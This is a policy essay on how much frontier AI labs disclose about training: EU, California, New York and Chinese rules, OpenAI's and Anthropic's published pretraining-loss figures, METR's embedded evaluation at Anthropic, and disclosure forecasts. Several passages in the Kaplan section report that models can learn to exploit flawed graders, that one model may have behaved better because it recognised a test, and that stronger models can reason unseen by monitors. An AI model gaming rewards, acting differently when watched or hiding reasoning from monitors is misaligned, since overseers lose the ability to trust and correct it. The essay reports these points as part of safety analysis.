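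The rules are stricter for models with "systemic risk". This category includes any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, unless its developer can show that it doesn't belong there. The documentation for these models must also describe safety tests, attempts to make the model misbehave, and any fine-tuning. Under the code's safety chapter, companies send the AI Office a report on each of these models without being asked. The report includes a high-level account of how they trained the model, but it doesn't have to include a table of settings either.

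### Enforcement and confidentiality

Companies have had to follow these rules since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand the documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether a company is complying. It could demand a learning rate, for example, if it explained why it needed one. The office can also test a model itself and request access to source code.

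The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion, based on its annualized third-quarter revenue. Companies have until August 2027 to document models that were on the European market before August 2025.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, came into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponements don't apply to general-purpose models, so their developers still have to write the documentation that Article 53 requires.

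Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets they learn about in their work, including source code, except in cases covered by EU trade secret law, such as a person revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the article favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", which the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access by claiming confidentiality. The post appeared a year before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so its claims about how companies would use the article were predictions. The argument is strongest for settings like most hyperparameters, which have obvious commercial value but no obvious connection to safety.

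Some evidence suggests that the code has not made training more transparent. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher than non-signers on their 2025 transparency index, but most of the difference came from information about how people may use the models. The comparison also doesn't show that signing caused the difference.

### The exemption for open models

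The EU AI Act exempts some open models from the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. To qualify, a company must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The company still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably qualifies for the exemption. Training took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP assuming 40% utilisation, which is well below the compute threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI never published the learning rate, and under the exemption it would not have to document its training choices even for the AI Office. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to reach rung 3 of the ladder of disclosure, but not to go on to rung 4.

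### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their weights from theft. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report with its release date, languages and intended uses, a summary of their risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

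Neither document has to describe the model's architecture or training, so a lab can keep its learning rate private without a trade secret exemption. SB 53's exemption matters mainly for safety information. A company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years.

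California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and requires the largest developers to regularly send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these documents through public-records requests. The documents cover safety rather than how the models were trained, so state officials would not normally learn a model's batch size from them.

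The state can also impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a large developer that breaks its own published framework. Anthropic earned that amount about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to give away trade secrets.

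New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows SB 53, with the same compute threshold and similar rules on what companies must publish and may redact. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will supervise the companies, but the act doesn't require them to give that office their training settings.

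### The problem with compute thresholds

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It required companies training models above that level to report their plans, security measures and test results to the federal government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had used that much compute. Compute was a convenient measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

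European and American laws use different thresholds:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Legal effect | Models near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The EU generally treats the model as general-purpose | GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³, is above it |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes systemic risk | Llama 3 405B is above it; DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining is just below |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York treat the model as a frontier model | Most Claude models released in 2026 are below it |

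The guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ* set the lowest threshold and also require that the model can generate text, speech, images or video.

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so a small difference in compute can have a large legal effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU counts later training too, so the model would cross the threshold if post-training added a little over 3%. Kimi K3 would cross it after about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly as many as Moonshot used for K2. Moonshot hasn't published K3's token count, so outsiders can't tell whether the presumption applies to K3.

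Some of the most capable models are below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude showed. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework from a company that has trained even one model above the threshold, but it requires a release report only for models that are themselves above it. Anthropic could therefore lawfully release a very capable model below the threshold without a report.

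This gap may grow. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its research or ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. Better training methods would compensate for the smaller runs. The developer would still need a lot of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but a threshold for single models wouldn't count much of that.

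Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That would bring many more models under the state laws, but the effect might not last. If training becomes about three times as efficient each year, as Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated, the change would offset only about two years of progress. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the state should change its definitions.

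Secrecy about training also makes it hard for the public to see which models the laws cover. Neither state requires companies to publish their training compute. Vladimir Nesov's two estimates for Claude Opus 4 differed by a factor of four and lay on opposite sides of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Office can ask the company for the figure, but it can't share it if the company has a valid claim to secrecy.

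### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Congress could override the state laws by passing its own, which is called pre-emption. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order can't repeal them. *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, describes a White House proposal to pre-empt state laws. Congress had not enacted the proposal by July 2026.

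At the end of September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse and that Trump still opposed federal AI legislation. State legislatures kept passing laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, companies would no longer have to publish safety frameworks in either state. Disclosure of hyperparameters would be unaffected because neither law covers it.

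On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. All these groups report to a committee of independent directors on the company's board.

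The accord gives the company's directors information about safety controls, but it doesn't commit the company to publish the audit or send it to the government. It creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but didn't say who might serve on it.

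Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not specifying who counts as an independent auditor or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safety controls assessed by the firm that designed them, or leave major risks out of the audit. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but she describes the gap accurately.

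The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited this promise in November, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. He argued that discussing perplexity, another way of expressing loss, could further the accord's goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Jakub Pachocki as saying that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. The accord did not require OpenAI to publish the figures, and they included no training settings.

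### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier labs would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

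These measures would probably give officials more information about training than any current American law does. Officials deciding whether to block a run would need to know about it before it started, and they might reasonably ask about its compute, its reinforcement learning tasks or an unusual architecture. The measures would not require labs to publish these details. The learning rate would seldom help an official judge whether a run was dangerous.

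### China's draft export controls

Under China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI, inspectors can require a company that offers a service to the public in China to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithms work. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The measures don't specify how much detail about an algorithm is enough.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to giving foreign customers access to it through a website, an app or an API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Other open-source exports would go through a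 simplified licensing process.

The exemption favours labs that have already published. DeepSeek wouldn't need a licence to share the methods in its V4 report with a foreign partner, because anyone can read them, but a lab with an equally good unpublished method might need one.

The draft's effect on new publications is less clear. Posting a restricted method online for the first time could count as an export, because foreigners could then read it. A lab might try to publish before the final list takes effect, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The effect will depend largely on how quickly the commerce ministry grants the simplified licences.

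A learning rate is unlikely to need a licence by itself, but Chinese labs usually publish their settings in the same reports as their new methods. If a lab delayed a report because one method in it was restricted, the ordinary settings would be delayed too.

### Do regulators get the recipe?

The public gets safety policies and summaries in California, and will in New York. In the EU, the public is entitled to a summary of the training data. Regulators don't normally receive the full training recipe, even in confidence. The EU's AI Office, which has the strongest powers, would normally receive a description too general for another team to repeat the run, while California's officials receive information about incidents and risks.

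Lawmakers have mostly required information that helps people judge dangers or enforce copyright, which often differs from what labs publish voluntarily. For example, the EU and California require summaries of training data but not learning rates, which DeepSeek publishes without disclosing its data sources. A closed lab could comply with all these laws without telling the public how many layers its model has.

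## Can a lab be held to account without publishing its recipe?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more than any law required, though neither published its training settings. Both released the pretraining loss of their models and committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Anyone can use the published loss to see how well a model predicts text, but not how the company trained it. The evaluators can find that out, but may not be free to share it.

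### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) reported the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before reinforcement learning. It argued that training a language model amounts to building a compressor. If the model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, or about 1.3 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761, about 1.1 bits, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732.

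Pachocki wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress. According to 机器之心, he argued that it sums up broad ability in one number and does not hit a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and a lab can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that may bring new risks.

The figures show competitors how far ahead or behind OpenAI is, as he acknowledged, but not which methods to copy.

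Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading models' chains of thought. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He did not know what they would be and thought labs might not be testing for them.

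### How fast is the loss falling?

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, analysed the figures two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as about four to ten times.

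The difference matters for any limit. At the faster rate, OpenAI would go from the unreleased model's 0.732 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in two and a half to four months. At the older rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take more than two years.

There are reasons to be careful with the trend. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admitted there wasn't much of it. If OpenAI's recent models wrote some of that code, it might be easier for similar models to predict, for reasons unrelated to general ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubted but thought possible.

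OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

A faster fall in loss also doesn't prove that research itself has sped up. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, and Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's graph. gw did not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thought METR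 should have discussed it.

The capability indices didn't accelerate to the same extent. One of these is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On 5 December METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can often write pages of reasoning first, so loss and benchmark scores need not improve equally. METR called this a hypothesis and had reviewed the note presenting it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

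Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised OpenAI's openness but wanted to see the loss plotted against training compute. Without that graph, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore on rung 1 of the ladder, which covers outcomes, and the missing compute figures belong on rung 2.

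### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Anthropic answered Pachocki's article on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called it a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own curve. The loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 (March 2023) to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Most of the fall came recently, since three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of about 0.279.

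Kaplan also disclosed figures for three unreleased models. The latest, from November, had a loss of 0.225, and Anthropic was already using it internally. Without the disclosure, outsiders could not have known how far it was ahead of Fable 5.2.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The table, drawn from figures in 机器之心, supports his first objection. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and higher scores are better.

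| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 while allowing it to build o3, the more capable model. This is a strong argument against a limit based on loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. The scores in the table favour Claude slightly, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration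 and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public.

The same figures can help explain past improvements. In 2024, Anthropic released a much better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without explaining the improvement. That version, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss as the original, so the gain probably came from later training. Mowshowitz similarly inferred that most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, because the two models had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart.

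Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily make their loss look worse to stay within a limit. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, and some ways of raising it don't harm the finished model. But to lower its score on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

Finally, Kaplan fears that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of graded tasks. If a grading rule has a flaw, intensive training can teach the model to exploit it. To support his concern, Kaplan cited automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for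 Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

That is thin evidence, as Kaplan admitted. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The four models differ mainly in size, so they don't show what happens when a lab trains a small model much harder. Stronger pretraining also has a risk, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan replied that the models that monitor them should improve too.

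### Why the two curves can't be compared

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of different labs' loss curves are comparable, because each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it predicts better than GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss is 0.761. If the losses were directly comparable, even Claude 1 would have been far past Pachocki's window in 2023.

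A model's loss depends heavily on the text used to measure it. Program code follows strict rules and is usually easier to predict than a novel, so the same model can have a low loss on code and a high loss on fiction.

The tokeniser matters too. Before Anthropic published its figures, Davidmanheim pointed out that its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss on each token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, and each has a total loss of 200 over the whole passage. If one tokeniser splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, then:

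loss per token = 200 / 250 = 0.80 for the first model

loss per token = 200 / 320 = 0.625 for the second model

Dividing the total by 1,000 characters gives 0.2 for both, so labs could remove this difference by reporting loss per character. They would also have to use the same text, and it would have to be private, because the models have probably trained on any well-known public text. An outside body could keep a collection of such text and test every lab's models on it before reinforcement learning.

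### A loss figure depends on hidden settings

Even with the same text and tokeniser, a lab could change its reported loss by adjusting how it lowers the learning rate at the end of training. This decay lets the weights settle, which can noticeably lower the loss over a small part of the run.

A lab that measured its model before this decay finished would report a higher loss. It could then complete the decay during later training and end up with much the same product. 机器之心 lists the decay among Kaplan's examples of ways to distort the figure, along with adding a second training objective, replacing next-token prediction with another method of generating text, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training text.

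A distortion of about 4% or 5% in the reported loss could make a new generation of models look like the previous one. The loss of Anthropic's November model was 0.012, or about 5%, below that of Fable 5.2, and the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model was about 4% below that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A lab could mislead outsiders without meaning to. If its engineers started keeping the learning rate high until post-training because that worked better, the measured loss might rise while the models improved. Outsiders who saw only the loss curve could mistake this for a slowdown in progress.

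A reader therefore needs some of the training settings to interpret the loss. The most important is the schedule, especially how far the learning rate had fallen when the lab measured the loss. The reader also needs to know the training objective, the tokeniser and the kind of test text. The peak learning rate and the batch size matter much less, since they affect the loss mainly by making the model better or worse, which is what the measurement should detect. A lab could disclose the end of its schedule without revealing much that a competitor would want. Alternatively, all labs could agree to reduce the learning rate to the same small fraction of its peak before measuring the loss, on a copy of the model if necessary. Someone with access to each lab would still have to check that it had done so.

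### METR inside Anthropic

METR had published the results of such an arrangement a few weeks earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

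Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Scores on AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

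Readers can examine the benchmark calculation but not much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material was confidential and could have helped other developers move faster. This is the usual commercial argument for withholding hyperparameters, but here it also had a safety purpose, because Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow down.

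METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much of the argument is missing, but must trust METR's judgement about the missing part. That takes a good deal of trust, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine them.

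Anthropic may have since published some of what it removed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures on 5 November and published them on 4 December, after OpenAI had released its own. In that case, how Anthropic judges what would help competitors too much might depend partly on what they have already disclosed.

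### What confidential access revealed

Access let METR find a discrepancy that the public could not have seen. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

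The public sentence was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, though not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also criticised a company that controlled its access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey about the use of AI models, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and question framing.

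The terms of access can be less favourable. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version it called "railfree", and the model's unedited chains of thought, and also answered a questionnaire. This access was good for testing behaviour, but METR could see much less of how OpenAI trained its model than it later saw of training at Anthropic.

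### Anthropic's development metrics and embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that a lab could publish regularly: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop the actions of AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures, which it expected to change if labs agreed to slow down.

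Outsiders would learn more from a breakdown of how Anthropic uses its compute than they do from its total spending on computing. A breakdown would show whether a company was moving chips into research, even if no single training run became larger. But it would not show how much compute went into a particular model, and outsiders have no independent way to check the figures.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. Kaplan wants them to test unreleased models in particular, since labs may use those models to speed up their research before the public knows the models exist.

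This would go further than METR's eleven-week assessment or the auditors in the White House accord, who report to a company's directors. Its value to the public will depend on who chooses the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and what they can publish if the company objects. If companies keep the right to redact anything non-public, embedded evaluators may often have to give the public a conclusion without the evidence for it, as METR did.

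### What would still require a published recipe?

Loss figures, evaluators and recipes answer different questions:

| Question | Published loss | Evaluator inside the lab | Published recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is pretraining improving faster than before? | Yes, if the lab always measures it the same way | Yes | Only by comparing several recipes |
| Does the company follow its safety procedures? | No | Yes, with enough access | No |
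| Did a model exceed a legal compute threshold? | No | Yes, from internal records | Yes, by calculation |
| Which training choice caused a behaviour? | No | Only if the lab runs or shares comparisons | Anyone with enough chips can test it |
| Can other researchers repeat the work? | No | No | Yes, if it includes the data and code |

For some purposes an evaluator would be better than a published recipe. Readers of DeepSeek's reports have to trust that the company used the learning rates it printed, because hardly anyone could afford to repeat the run, but an evaluator could look at the training logs. An evaluator could also have settled much of the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI having to publish the design, by checking whether the model reused its layers and whether Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was accurate.

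Checking a company's claims also doesn't usually require every hyperparameter. Knowing where the learning-rate schedule ends helps interpret a loss figure, and knowing the amount of training text helps calculate compute. The number of attention heads would seldom matter to anyone assessing safety.

Publishing a recipe lets people the company did not choose look for problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI published its early rule for dividing compute between model size and training text in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it two years later after training more than 400 models. An evaluator at OpenAI could have confirmed that the company was following its own rule without discovering that the rule was wrong.

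## How might disclosure change by 2035?

In 2035 the public will probably still not know the learning rates of the best closed models, though auditors or regulators might. In 2022 Ben Cottier published probabilities for what labs would disclose about training, alongside his comparison of models similar to GPT-3, and several of his forecasts can now be checked against events. Apparently nobody has published such probabilities since, although forecasters often estimate when AI will reach particular abilities.

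### Cottier's forecasts after four years

Cottier expected the leading labs to publish less because they would want to keep their lead and protect commercial secrets. He also thought some might keep quiet about their models' abilities to avoid attracting regulation.

| Forecast made in 2022 | Confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In every later year, the top three developers will be more closed on average than in 2022 | 70% | True so far; no fixed end date |
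| Google will release fewer of its best language models | 65% | True so far |
| For five years, at least one developer will stay within a year of the leaders and spread its models on purpose | 70% | True now, doubtful in 2023 and 2024 |
| For five years, groups without access will create enough demand for such releases | 80% | Probably true so far |
| After five years, this openness will shrink substantially | Over 50% | Too early to judge before 2028 |

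In 2022 the top three developers, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, all published full tables of hyperparameters. Today the top three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them discloses even the number of weights in its flagship model. OpenAI has shared more by releasing gpt-oss and, recently, loss figures, but these don't replace the missing tables.

The 70% forecast covered publication in general. Cottier thought there was "still a strong incentive" for researchers to publish hyperparameters, but OpenAI stopped doing so the following March. He got the direction right, but little in his evidence suggested that hyperparameter tables would disappear so soon.

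His forecast about Google was about trained models, not papers. Google had let anyone download T5, a model with 11 billion weights, in 2019 and Switch Transformer in 2021. Krywko notes that Google and OpenAI now offer separate families of open-weight models but don't release the weights of their most capable systems.

Cottier's 70% and 80% forecasts together imply about a 56% chance that challengers would keep releasing strong models until the end of 2027. Meta, his example of a possible challenger, described its largest Llama 3 model as comparable to GPT-4 but released it 16 months after GPT-4, outside his one-year limit. The gap has since shrunk to about 4.4 months, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

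Cottier wrote before today's main challengers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, started in 2023. He mentioned one Chinese open model, GLM-130B, but identified the push for openness with Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience. Meta's best models are now closed, and EleutherAI and BigScience have not since released a model near the frontier. The pattern he described has continued with different companies. He also imagined a rich developer acting out of generosity to people without access, whereas Moonshot seems to have had strong commercial reasons for releasing its weights.

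He gave two reasons why openness might shrink after 2027. The leaders might get so far ahead that nobody could replicate their models, or the challengers might decide that releasing such powerful models was too dangerous. The first looks unlikely while the leaders are about four months ahead.

From here, disclosure could change in at least five ways, and several could happen together.

### Closed labs publish results but not recipes

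The closed labs could continue to publish measures of their models' quality, such as loss, without disclosing how they trained the models. Loss figures don't reveal a lab's methods, so a lab gives up less by publishing them than by publishing its training recipe.

One lab's disclosure also puts pressure on the others. Eight days after OpenAI published its loss figures, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other frontier labs to do the same. He thought the figures didn't need to be comparable between labs at first, because the trend within each company's models mattered most. He wrote that if Anthropic considered loss a poor measure, it should explain why. Four days later Anthropic published its figures and its objections. Kaplan acknowledged that labs rarely share such data and wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI.

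Neither company has to keep publishing its loss, however, and either could stop when the curve becomes embarrassing or could reveal too much to a rival. A curve from Google, xAI or Meta would be an early sign that the practice is spreading. A commitment to publish on fixed dates would be stronger evidence, because it would make it harder for a lab to drop bad results quietly.

More measures of this kind wouldn't necessarily lead labs to disclose more training settings. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) plans to track two things in 2027: AI's share of model development, and any improvement in people's ability to monitor AI systems. Labs could report on both without disclosing settings such as the learning rate.

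### A law or pacing agreement requires disclosure

An agreement to limit pretraining loss might require labs to show their recipes to inspectors. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simple version of Jakub Pachocki's idea, in which labs train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. The main enforcement problem it raises is that labs might cheat.

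Their example is a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its average loss infinite, and the model would seem to be nowhere near the limit.

Inspectors would easily notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets to catch subtler ones. Inspectors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases, such as a change of training objective, would remain open to argument. Inspectors with this much access could presumably also see the learning rate and batch size.

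A limit might also require inspectors to look at research that a lab hasn't used. If labs are allowed to invent better training methods but not apply them to larger runs, the unused methods accumulate. A company that broke the agreement could then catch up quickly, and other developers could benefit from a leak or theft. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms too. To enforce that, inspectors would probably have to follow a lab's small experiments as well as its main runs.

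Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal even in its simple form, although they think other ways of slowing AI would work better. They assume that a reasonable third party would judge compliance, and note that Pachocki didn't name one.

Labs might also have to disclose more to one another. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, Pachocki wrote that frontier developers should have "shared transparency standards" and agree on how to evaluate very capable models and challenge the case that those models are safe. Labs could probably meet such standards by sharing test results, so rivals might learn much less than inspectors would.

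Governments could impose similar duties by law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving September's White House accord legal force. But the accord doesn't cover training settings, so making it binding wouldn't by itself give officials access to them. A better early sign would be a new inspectorate with the right to read training code.

### Labs publish the settings of retired models

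A lab gives up less by publishing its training hyperparameters once it has moved on to better methods, so it could keep them secret while a model is on sale and publish them a few years later. The nearest precedent is xAI's practice of releasing older Grok models.

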